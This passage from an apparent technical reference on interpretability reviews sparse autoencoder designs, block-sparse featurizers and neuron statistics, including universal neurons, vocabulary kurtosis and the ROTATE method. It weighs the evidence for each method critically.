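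The researchers also searched for groups in one SAE without using labels. They report recovering three of the nine concepts they had studied (temperature, colours and political bias) and finding a new group that follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But they describe the search as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to mixtures of concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they had little success with similar methods on SAEs for vision models.

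These groups may help explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, individual directions matched poorly, but the activity of the latents on any one shape matched well. Two SAEs could divide the same circle at different points and both represent it correctly. Some of this agreement is expected because all the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the same activation vectors.

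### The geometry that each featurizer assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE design can find only concepts with a certain geometry. They define a latent's receptive field as the set of activation vectors that make it active. For a latent to represent exactly one concept, its receptive field has to match the region the concept occupies. The encoder's formula limits the shapes a receptive field can take, so choosing an encoder means making an assumption about the concepts, a correspondence they call a duality.

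A ReLU latent is active when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary at 0.8 on the first coordinate isolates Monday on the circle, because Monday is at 1 and its neighbours are at 0.62. But a flat boundary can't isolate a concept that lies between two others along the same direction, so this design can fail when concepts differ in magnitude, as in an onion representation.

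The same limit applies to JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A TopK latent is active only if it is among the $k$ largest, which gives it a more flexible receptive field based on angles. However, $k$ is the same for every input, so TopK can't use two latents for a simple concept and 20 for a complicated one.

To show how a different assumption could guide the design, Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, an SAE based on distances:

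$$z = \text{sparsemax}\left(-\lambda \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2\right)$$

Each $W_i$ is a prototype, a point in activation space, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly a latent's activity falls with distance. The sparsemax function converts the scores into nonnegative values that sum to 1 and sets low scores to exactly zero. If $\lambda = 1$ and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the latents have the values 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

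| Design | How concepts must be separated | Can the number of active latents vary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | By a flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | By angle | No |
| SpaDE | By distance | Yes |

Two tests on artificial data matched these assumptions fairly well. In one, clusters of points in a plane stood for concepts, and a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest but not others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

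The other test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three designs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% in nearly all cases.

SpaDE also did best on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. In the vision model DINOv2, its best latents had the highest F1 scores for all ten image classes tested and perfect scores for four.

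The tests are good evidence that SAE designs aren't interchangeable. They are weaker evidence for SpaDE, since Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they tested. The concepts in their study were also mutually exclusive, which gives prototypes an advantage. But a sentence can mention both a day and a colour. With seven days and seven colours, 14 directions can represent all 49 combinations by addition. A dictionary of prototypes might need 49, because each prototype stands for one combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove a more general version of this limitation. On Llama's activations, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while most direction-based SAEs explained around 85%.

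### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer retains the advantage of addition but replaces single directions with small groups of directions, called blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced three versions in *Structuring Sparsity*. They assume that an activation vector is the sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions, each in its own subspace:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_gD_g + \varepsilon$$

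Here $S$ is the set of active features, $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains the coordinates within the block, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A block for the days of the week would have two directions. The length of $z_g$ would show whether a day is present, and its angle would show which day.

#### A penalty on active blocks

The ideal code minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z \rVert_{2,0}$$

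where $\lVert z \rVert_{2,0}$ is the number of blocks with any activity. Fel and colleagues derive this penalty from a simple probabilistic model. Each feature is present with probability $\pi$, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume $V$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code then minimises the expression above, with

$$\lambda = \sigma^2\log\left(\frac{(1-\pi)V}{\pi}\right)$$

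A rarer feature has a smaller $\pi$, so switching it on incurs a larger penalty. Once it is on, the penalty is the same at every position in the ball. An ordinary penalty on total activity would vary with position. It would be 1 for a day at (1, 0) but 1.41 for a point an eighth of a turn away, at (0.71, 0.71), so the code would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes within the block.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the three versions approximate it:

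- The vanilla version calculates all the blocks with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ longest.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but its encoder is the decoder transposed, up to a learned scale, and the directions within each block are perpendicular.
- The group lasso version shortens every block by a fixed amount and removes any that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, a block of length 3 shrinks to 2, and one of length 0.8 disappears.

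None of them applies ReLU to the coordinates. A block can therefore use negative values and cover a whole circle with two directions.

#### Results on artificial data

Fel and colleagues tested the method on sums of points from known lines and curved shapes. They measured how much of each feature's variance a featurizer could recover from the unit that best matched that feature.

| Featurizer | Share of variance recovered |
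|---|---|
| Block-sparse, three versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| MFA | 0.38 |
| Upper limit, using the true features | 0.99 |

SMixAE and MFA are two other recent methods with multidimensional units. Replacing SMixAE's activation function with a signed, block-sparse one raised its score to 0.85. MFA treats each vector as coming from a single component, so it can't properly represent a sum of components. Changing it to add its components raised its score to 0.88. These results suggest that block sparsity and addition matter more than the details of any one method.

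The comparison with the SAE appears fair. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the SAE could use its best group of latents, with as many latents as a block had directions. However, they generated the data with the same formula that the method assumes. The experiment therefore shows that block-sparse featurizers work when the assumption is true, but doesn't show that it is true of any trained network.

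#### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues studied the vision model DINOv3, whose true features are unknown, by comparing how many bits different codes need to describe its activations to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. For example, specifying which six of 30 directions are active takes about 19 bits, but if the directions are grouped into ten blocks of three, specifying which two blocks are active takes about 5.5. Larger blocks also have more coordinates to describe, which eventually cancels the saving. Blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those of an SAE at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested.

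Fel and colleagues also measured each block's stable rank, its total squared activity divided by the largest amount along any one direction. Like the participation ratio, it estimates how many dimensions the activity fills. The average was only about three, even though 16 dimensions were available. They conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions. But a block that holds three unrelated one-dimensional features of equal size also has a stable rank of 3, so this conclusion requires evidence that each block contains a single concept.

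The clearest example of such a block comes from InceptionV1, an older image network with neurons that each detect curves of a particular orientation. Individual SAE latents also respond to narrow ranges of orientation, but a single 16-dimensional block responds to all orientations. As a curve rotates once, parts of the block's activity go through one, two or three cycles, and these patterns explain 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, respectively. Any activity that repeats with each rotation can be written as a sum of such cycles, so the evidence is the large share of variance that the first three explain. The two-cycle pattern might explain why some curve neurons respond equally to orientations 180° apart.

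In another experiment, Fel and colleagues rendered 12 objects under a moving sun and searched DINOv3 for blocks that followed the lighting. One block followed the amount of light on the object and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. This is good evidence that the model represents lighting separately from objects, but it is less relevant to curves, because the length of the first block tracked the amount of light, a single graded quantity that one direction could also represent.

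Individual blocks also detected image classes better than SAE latents did. With 64 active units, maps of where units were active were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. The blocks have 256 active coordinates, compared with 64 for the SAE, so their greater capacity may explain part of the difference. In the image generator SDXL, moving within one block produced pretzels of many shapes, which suggests that blocks are useful for controlling a model as well as describing it.

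### Features that split or share blocks

Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana co-wrote the papers on the duality, on concept manifolds and on block-sparse featurizers, so the independent analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram is especially useful. They studied the Grassmannian version on artificial data with 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, where each input had four active features. They gave the featurizer favourable settings, with 256 blocks of three dimensions and exactly four active at a time.

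The table shows the average share of variance recovered, both when features occurred independently and when some tended to occur together. The SAE had the same number of parameters, and the two grouping methods combined its latents after training.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
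| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The results confirm the advantage over SAEs, but it is much smaller when researchers group the SAE's latents sensibly. The block-sparse score of 0.77 is also well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported on their own data.

Some features split between two blocks, which was the main problem. Which features split depended on the random starting point, and every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four. This is a serious problem for real networks because nobody knows how many features are active on a given input.

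Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. Early in training, both blocks began to respond to the same feature, and their subspaces became more similar for a while. The subspaces then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, each covering part of the feature. The researchers suspect that small early differences between the blocks reinforce themselves, but they don't fully understand the cause.

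The remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents two blocks with similar subspaces from being active on the same input. If the overlap between the blocks keeps growing, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, the method raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

The opposite problem also occurred, with up to three one-dimensional features sharing a single block, which makes the stable rank in DINOv3 harder to interpret. Using blocks of different sizes did not solve this with any of the four selection rules that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

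They also trained block-sparse featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP. Removing blocks affected the expected features, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. They describe these experiments only briefly, but the finding suggests that one block doesn't usually contain a whole concept in real models.

### A proposed space for feature integration

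Block-sparse featurizers still assume that the contributions of different features add together. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that networks also encode how features combine, in a second "feature integration" space that uses the same neurons as the features. For example, "surprise" might lead to joy when combined with "birthday" but to anxiety with "diagnosis".

To test this, he added two components to an SAE for a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, one linear and one that depends on the products of pairs of latents. Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. It also roughly halved the excess disturbance to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

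These improvements are weak evidence for a separate space, because nearly all of them came from the linear component. Alone, it reduced the disturbance by 50.9%, compared with 51.9% for both components. If the linear component takes the same latents $f$ as input as the SAE's decoder $D$, a single different decoder could replace both, since $Df + Wf = (D + W)f$. The gain would then have to come from a difference in training.

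Claflin also found that the latents in the combined model formed two groups, one with small weights and one with larger weights. He interprets the group with small weights as specialising in integration. But by his measure, integration accounted for 83% of that group's contribution and 71% of the other's, so the specialisation is modest. The groups were also found in his combined model and may not exist in the language model itself.

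The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on one integration feature, selected from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing it affected the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't additive ($p = 0.027$), while changing a comparison feature had no such effect. This is a weak result for a feature chosen from so many. The texts that activated integration features most strongly also contained mainly punctuation and words like "that". Combinations of features may well matter, but these experiments don't show that they occupy a separate space.

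### The case for single directions

Some researchers who criticise single-direction SAEs still recommend keeping them. Goodfire calls them a useful tool for decomposing activations, provided that users remember their limitations. A single direction is the simplest possible unit, is easy to compute with, and is the right unit for some features. Hindupur and colleagues give truth as an example of a one-dimensional concept, and a three-dimensional block could mix such a concept with others.

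An SAE that reconstructs activations well retains the information about curves but scatters it over many latents. Researchers can sometimes recover the curve by grouping latents, which closed most of the gap between SAEs and block-sparse featurizers in Jerpelea and Ananthram's independent data. Researchers who use blocks instead have to choose the block size in advance and may still have to look for features that have split.

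The evidence for blocks comes almost entirely from artificial data and vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would poorly match how language or video models represent information. They suggest that hierarchical or temporal structures may need other kinds of units.

The better choice also depends on the question. A latent for Monday is enough to detect mentions of Monday, and its narrow receptive field is an advantage. But explaining how a model works out which day comes three days after Monday requires the whole circle, because the answer depends on how the days are arranged.

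## Using neuron and weight statistics to search for features

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand. If neurons that represent a single feature have a recognisable signature, researchers can rank neurons by it and inspect the most promising ones first. They can also look for a similar signature in the weights without running the model on any text.

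### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron is more likely to be meaningful if training produces it again from a different random starting point. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for such neurons in five GPT2-medium models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

The researchers ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they took the correlation with its best match in each of the other models and averaged the four values. They subtracted a baseline from this average to get the neuron's excess correlation. They calculated the baseline in the same way, but replaced the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. For example, a neuron whose best matches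 average 0.8 and whose baseline is 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT2-small. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed. We would expect this if most features are spread over several neurons, because each training run can spread them differently.

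#### The statistical profile

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons usually had large weights, a strongly negative bias and a low activation density. Their activations also had very high skew and kurtosis, while those of the other neurons typically had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the skew and kurtosis of each neuron's total input, before the activation function. The activation function itself skews the values. After a ReLU, a Gaussian total input has a skew of about 1.6 and a kurtosis of about 5.4, so an ordinary neuron measured at its output would look slightly like a feature detector.

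The profile makes sense for a neuron that detects one rare feature, because its total is usually negative, which keeps the neuron off, but occasionally very positive. A total that adds up many small contributions tends to be Gaussian instead. The large weights suggest that these neurons are important, because weight decay penalises large weights.

Some of the association may come from how universality is defined. A signal that many neurons in a layer share will also appear in random mixtures of those neurons, so subtracting the baseline penalises neurons that follow it. The penalised neurons are likely to be the dense ones.

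Searching is also hard because universal neurons are rare. Suppose the profile fits 80% of universal neurons and only 5% of the others. Among 10,000 neurons, about 130 are universal, and 104 of those fit the profile, but so do about 494 of the others. Selecting neurons by the profile therefore raises the share that are universal from 1.3% to only 17%, which is useful but can't replace checking each neuron.

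#### What the universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues developed several hundred automated tests to classify the universal neurons. Each test splits the tokens by a property, such as whether they contain a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activations the split explains.

The most common kind of neuron responds to one word or part of a word, and most of these neurons are in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, to a part of speech or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

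Some universal neurons don't behave like rare features. The activations of position neurons, for instance, vary with the token's distance from the start of the text. Many universal neurons were also near duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so the number of universal neurons isn't the number of features.

### The sign of the bias

A neuron's bias is the easiest of these statistics to obtain because it is a single number in the model's weights. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied how the bias relates to the number of features a neuron responds to.

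Their main task used 512 features, each present with a probability of 1/64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original list. To measure whether a neuron responded to a single feature, they activated each feature alone and calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{the neuron's largest response to any feature}}{\text{the sum of its responses to all features}}$$

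A neuron that outputs 0.9 for one feature, 0.1 for another and 0 for the rest has $r = 0.9$. They called a neuron monosemantic (responding to one feature) if $r$ was above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates but contained very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The most monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases.

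As in the pentagon example, a negative bias helps keep interference from activating a single-feature neuron. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights match one feature's direction, and all feature directions have length one. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about ⅛, so eight other features present at strengths between 0 and 1 typically produce a combined interference of about 0.2, positive or negative. A bias of −0.4 would block nearly all of it, while the neuron's own feature at full strength would still produce an output of about 0.6.

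To test whether the bias influences the outcome, Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of around −1. This switched off every neuron, so they used weight decay to move the biases gradually towards zero until neurons began to activate. Networks at every learning rate then became highly monosemantic, with slightly lower loss. Negative biases can therefore steer training towards single-feature neurons as well as indicate their presence.

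On a harder task, in which the network had to calculate the absolute value of each feature, the negative starting biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or little weight decay. Even the most monosemantic networks on the main task kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

A negative bias doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one feature. The network that Adler and colleagues trained to detect pairs of inputs had clearly negative biases, but one of its neurons responded to four pairs. The bias also has to be compared with the neuron's average weighted input. A neuron with a bias of −1 is active on most inputs if its weighted input is usually around 3. In many recent language models, including those in the Llama family, the MLP neurons have no bias at all, so this signature can't be used.

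### Neurons that promote particular tokens

A neuron's output weights show what it does to the model's predictions. In a transformer, each neuron adds its output weight vector $w$ to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Multiplying $w$ by the model's output matrix $U$ gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = wU$$

A positive score means the neuron makes the token more likely when its activation is positive. This calculation is exact only for the direct path to the output, since it ignores later layers and the final normalisation.

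Vocabulary kurtosis, the kurtosis of these scores across all tokens, is high when the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the universal neurons in later layers had a clear pattern of this kind. Prediction neurons have high vocabulary kurtosis and positive skew because they raise the scores of a small set of tokens. One, for example, affects the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers.

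Some meaningful neurons have low vocabulary kurtosis. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. For example, one can raise the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lower the scores of those that don't. If the two groups are the same size and all scores within each group are identical, the kurtosis is 1, well below a Gaussian's.

Other neurons hardly affect the token scores directly. In one GPT2-medium model, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights had the smallest spread of scores. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation shrank the rest of the residual stream and the model's predictions became less certain. Sun and colleagues' nullspace latents appear to work in the same way. A list of the tokens that such a neuron promotes would be useless, but the neuron can be found by its combination of large weights and a tiny spread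 of scores.

### Searching for directions inside a neuron

A neuron that promotes several unrelated groups of tokens will usually have a lower vocabulary kurtosis than one that promotes a single group. For example, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a direction that gives ten tokens a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0 has a kurtosis of 98. Adding a second direction that does the same for ten other tokens gives a vector with a kurtosis of about 48. Turning this vector towards either of the original directions raises the kurtosis again.

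Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, turned this idea into a search method called ROTATE. They first checked the signal on "concept vectors", neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This comparison is somewhat circular, since concept vectors are known for coherent patterns in the same token scores. Better evidence comes from a related model whose vocabulary kurtosis was close to a Gaussian's at the start of training and rose sharply early on, so training creates the pattern.

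#### The search

ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector $w$ and reflects it to produce a new vector $v$ of the same length:

$$v = w - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

Changing $h$ can point $v$ in any direction. Gradient descent adjusts $h$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\left(1 + K(vU)\right) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where $K$ is the excess vocabulary kurtosis. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the other terms penalise moving away from the original vector. Without this penalty, the search could end at a high-kurtosis direction that has nothing to do with the neuron.

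In the example of two groups of ten tokens, the cosine between the combined vector and either original direction is about 0.7, so the penalty at either direction would be about 0.3. The optimum falls slightly short of that direction, because the kurtosis barely changes near its peak while the penalty is still rising. The resulting vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, may therefore still contain a little of the neuron's other content.

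Each search finds one channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and searches again from $w$. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector.

The models they studied, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, have neurons with two input vectors as well as an output vector. For an input $x$, the neuron's activation is

$$\sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

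where $\sigma$ is an activation function. The first factor mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the second determines whether its activation is positive or negative. ROTATE can decompose all three vectors. One Gemma neuron had a positive activation in technical text about negative and positive quantities, and a negative activation in phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector had separate channels for the two cases, one with tokens such as "negative" and another with tokens such as "until".

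#### Validation and baselines

The search needs no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues used two million tokens of text to describe and evaluate the channels. A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activated it most.

They then ran two main tests on the input side. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching sentences. To test completeness, they gave a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and had it pick the description of the relevant channel from five options, so chance accuracy was 20%.

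The baseline used the 15 SAE latents most closely aligned with each neuron's weights, described in two ways. The table gives the better of the two SAE results.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: SAE | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
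| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE did better in every case, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The random baseline also passed 17% to 25% of the time, although a test at this significance level should give only about 5% false positives, so a pass is weak evidence for any single channel. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose a neuron's weights.

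Two simpler methods did much worse on small samples of Gemma neurons. One repeatedly took the 50 highest-scoring tokens of $wU$ as a channel and masked them, and it scored 10% on faithfulness and 4% on completeness. The other was FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals. It also maximises kurtosis, but it scored 25% on faithfulness and 18% on completeness. High kurtosis alone is evidently not enough, and staying close to the neuron's own weights seems to matter.

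Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual channels from the neuron's weights $w$. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some of this difference follows from how the researchers matched inputs to channels. They assigned each input $x$ to the channel $v$ with the largest $v \cdot x$, and removing a channel of length one reduces the weighted input by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$. If $w \cdot v$ is 0.5, the reduction is 2 when $v \cdot x = 4$ but only 0.1 when $v \cdot x = 0.2$.

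On the output side, a neuron's output vector was inserted into the model, which was then made to describe the vector's content. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made those same tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though this increase varied widely.

The channels also produced useful descriptions of whole neurons. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activation in Llama. For inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by activation strength, it chose the ROTATE description over one from an established method based on top activations in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest inputs, ROTATE roughly tied with another baseline that combined these inputs with the neuron's top tokens. ROTATE's main advantage is therefore in describing what a neuron does at moderate activation strengths.

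#### Where the search fails

The search initially converged on "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and can have vectors of extreme length. They produce high kurtosis without representing any concept, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask known glitch tokens in advance.

Without masking between searches, ROTATE kept finding nearly the same channel. After 20 searches, the channels accounted for only 19% of the length of the neuron's weight vector, compared with 78% with masking. The results with masking were fairly stable, with four runs from different starting points finding channels with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

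In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own scores. Tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron's own scores provide almost no support for most of these tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude from these ranks that the channels reveal tokens that a direct reading of the neuron would miss. But the evidence that a channel belongs to its neuron comes from the behavioural tests, which many channels fail.

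ROTATE is also limited to features that line up with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it can't find features for position or for the model's confidence. They chose their main layers because those layers line up well with the vocabulary, and in layer 8 of Llama completeness fell to 36%.

### Classifying neurons by their inputs

The statistics so far describe a neuron's activations or weights separately. A theoretical proposal combines them to describe how a neuron's output relates to its inputs. It uses three quantities: whether the inputs are active at the same time, how strongly each one affects the neuron, and whether the neuron is active more or less often than its average input. Extreme values of these quantities define three types of neuron.

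| Type | Inputs occur together | Effect of each input | Neuron's activity compared with its average input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Yes | Weak or strong | About as frequent |
| Detection | Yes | Weak | Less frequent |
| Trigger | No | Strong | More frequent |

A fluid neuron passes on a graded quantity, such as a weighted average of its inputs, and may be interpretable only as part of a group. A detection neuron responds to a combination of inputs, as a circle detector does when it receives signals from several curve detectors. A trigger neuron responds to any of several alternatives, such as a dog's head facing left or right.

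Suppose a ReLU neuron has four inputs, each active (equal to 1) 10% of the time and 0 otherwise, and no two are ever active together. All four weights are 1 and the bias is −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5 whenever an input is active. The neuron is therefore active 4 × 10% = 40% of the time, four times as often as its average input, which makes it a trigger neuron.

The neuron's type depends on the data as well as the weights. If the same four inputs were always active together, the neuron would be active only 10% of the time, as often as each input. If they were independent, it would be active about 34% of the time. Changing the bias to −3.5 would make the neuron active only when all four inputs are. If that happened 2% of the time, it would count as a detection neuron.

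A high output frequency doesn't show that a trigger neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to apples, pears and plums may represent fruit, but one that responds to cars and cats is probably polysemantic, and both could have the same three statistics. The proposal suggests checking whether neurons in the next layer respond differently to the output depending on which input caused it. If they do, the output probably has several meanings.

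Real neurons can also combine the types. Adler and colleagues' neuron for four pairs detects a combination within each pair but responds to any of the pairs. If its eight inputs are independent and each is active 10% of the time, at least one pair is complete about 4% of the time, so the neuron looks like a detection neuron. If the two inputs in each pair always occur together and the pairs are independent, at least one pair is complete about 34% of the time, and the same neuron looks like a trigger neuron.

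The proposal included no data, so its three types are hypotheses. Researchers could first test it by measuring the three quantities in an image network whose neurons have already been studied. Known circle detectors should have the detection profile, and neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way should have the trigger profile. Measuring a whole layer would show whether the neurons form groups or are spread evenly between the extremes. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would show which patterns come from training.

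Interventions would be a stronger test. Removing one input from a trigger neuron should eliminate only its response to that input, whereas removing one input from a detection neuron should weaken its response to the whole combination. A transformer's MLP neurons take residual stream coordinates as inputs, and these are almost never exactly zero. The test would therefore work better on SAE latents, especially in Jacobian SAEs, where latents have few strong connections.

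### Matching signatures to search tools

The table below pairs the signatures described so far with the search tools they suggest. The pairings are this reference's own synthesis, not an established procedure, and are meant as starting points.

| Signature | Format it suggests | Where to look and with which tool |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron with low activation density, a negative bias, and high skew and kurtosis before the activation function | One rare feature in one neuron | Inspect the neuron directly, using inputs from its full range of activations |
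| Nearly Gaussian totals in most of a layer's neurons | Features spread over many neurons | Train an SAE on the whole layer |
| Output weights with high vocabulary kurtosis | A neuron that promotes or suppresses a few tokens | List the tokens with the highest and lowest scores |
| Output weights with low vocabulary kurtosis in a later layer | Possibly several groups of tokens in one neuron | Search for channels with ROTATE, then test them on text |
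| Large output weights with almost no effect on token scores | Control of the model's confidence through normalisation | Fix the neuron at different values and measure the entropy of the predictions |
| Dense latents in opposite pairs | A quantity with two signs that is present on most tokens | Treat the dense subspace as a unit and compare it with position or uncertainty |
| Latents that are active in related groups and fill only a few dimensions | A curve or another shape in a small subspace | Group the latents, or train a block-sparse featurizer |
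| Items with the same directions but different lengths | Order stored in magnitude | Use a probe that reads one item, subtracts it and reads the next |
| Few large derivatives between input and output latents | Sparse connections between features | Use Jacobian SAEs, then change the connected latents one at a time |
| A neuron or latent that is active more often than its inputs, which rarely coincide | One feature with several alternatives, or several unrelated features | Sort the activating examples by the responsible input and compare their effects on the next layer |

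## When a measurement misidentifies the format

The table above pairs each signature with a likely format, but a signature can also come from the measuring tool, the structure of the data or chance variation in training. For example, an SAE is trained to produce latents that are rarely active, so it tends to return them whether or not the network itself uses such features.

### The giraffe argument

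Interpretability researchers have debated this problem online using a thought experiment about a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers convert a user's request into fifty graded variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those variables into a picture, so nothing in them stands for a giraffe as such. If researchers train an SAE on these later layers, using requests for many animals, it will probably have one latent for giraffes and another for elephants. A larger SAE might add one for fat giraffes.

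The penalty on activity makes this outcome likely. Suppose the fifty variables have perpendicular directions of length one and all equal 1 for a giraffe. An SAE with one latent per variable needs all fifty latents, for a total activity of 50. The giraffe's vector has a length of √50, or about 7.1, so a single latent pointing along it gives the same reconstruction with a total activity of 7.1. SAE training therefore favours the animal latents if the dictionary has room for them.

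Setting the fifty variables to suitable values would make the model draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns. We would have no reason to expect this if the model stored a catalogue of known animals. But someone who counted these latents might conclude that the model stores thousands of animals in superposition.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes the general problem as a difference between features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model's computations use. The problem also affects more compact descriptions. For example, the activations might split neatly into fifty variables without the later layers using that structure. In the online discussion of the essay, the authors agree that this isn't a conclusive argument against studying activations.

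### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith makes a related argument in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The hypothesis is that any mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into directions in activation space, each with a specific function. If people can also understand each direction on its own, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Smith accepts that many features are directions, but he doubts that all of a network's computation works this way.

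One of his examples is the counter in a program's loop. It has an exact role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who labels latents by the texts that activate them could easily miss it. Another is the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching many moves ahead. It may select a move because of the search as a whole, without representing the reason in any one place. This example is less relevant to language models, which have no built-in search, but it shows that a system can use knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature.

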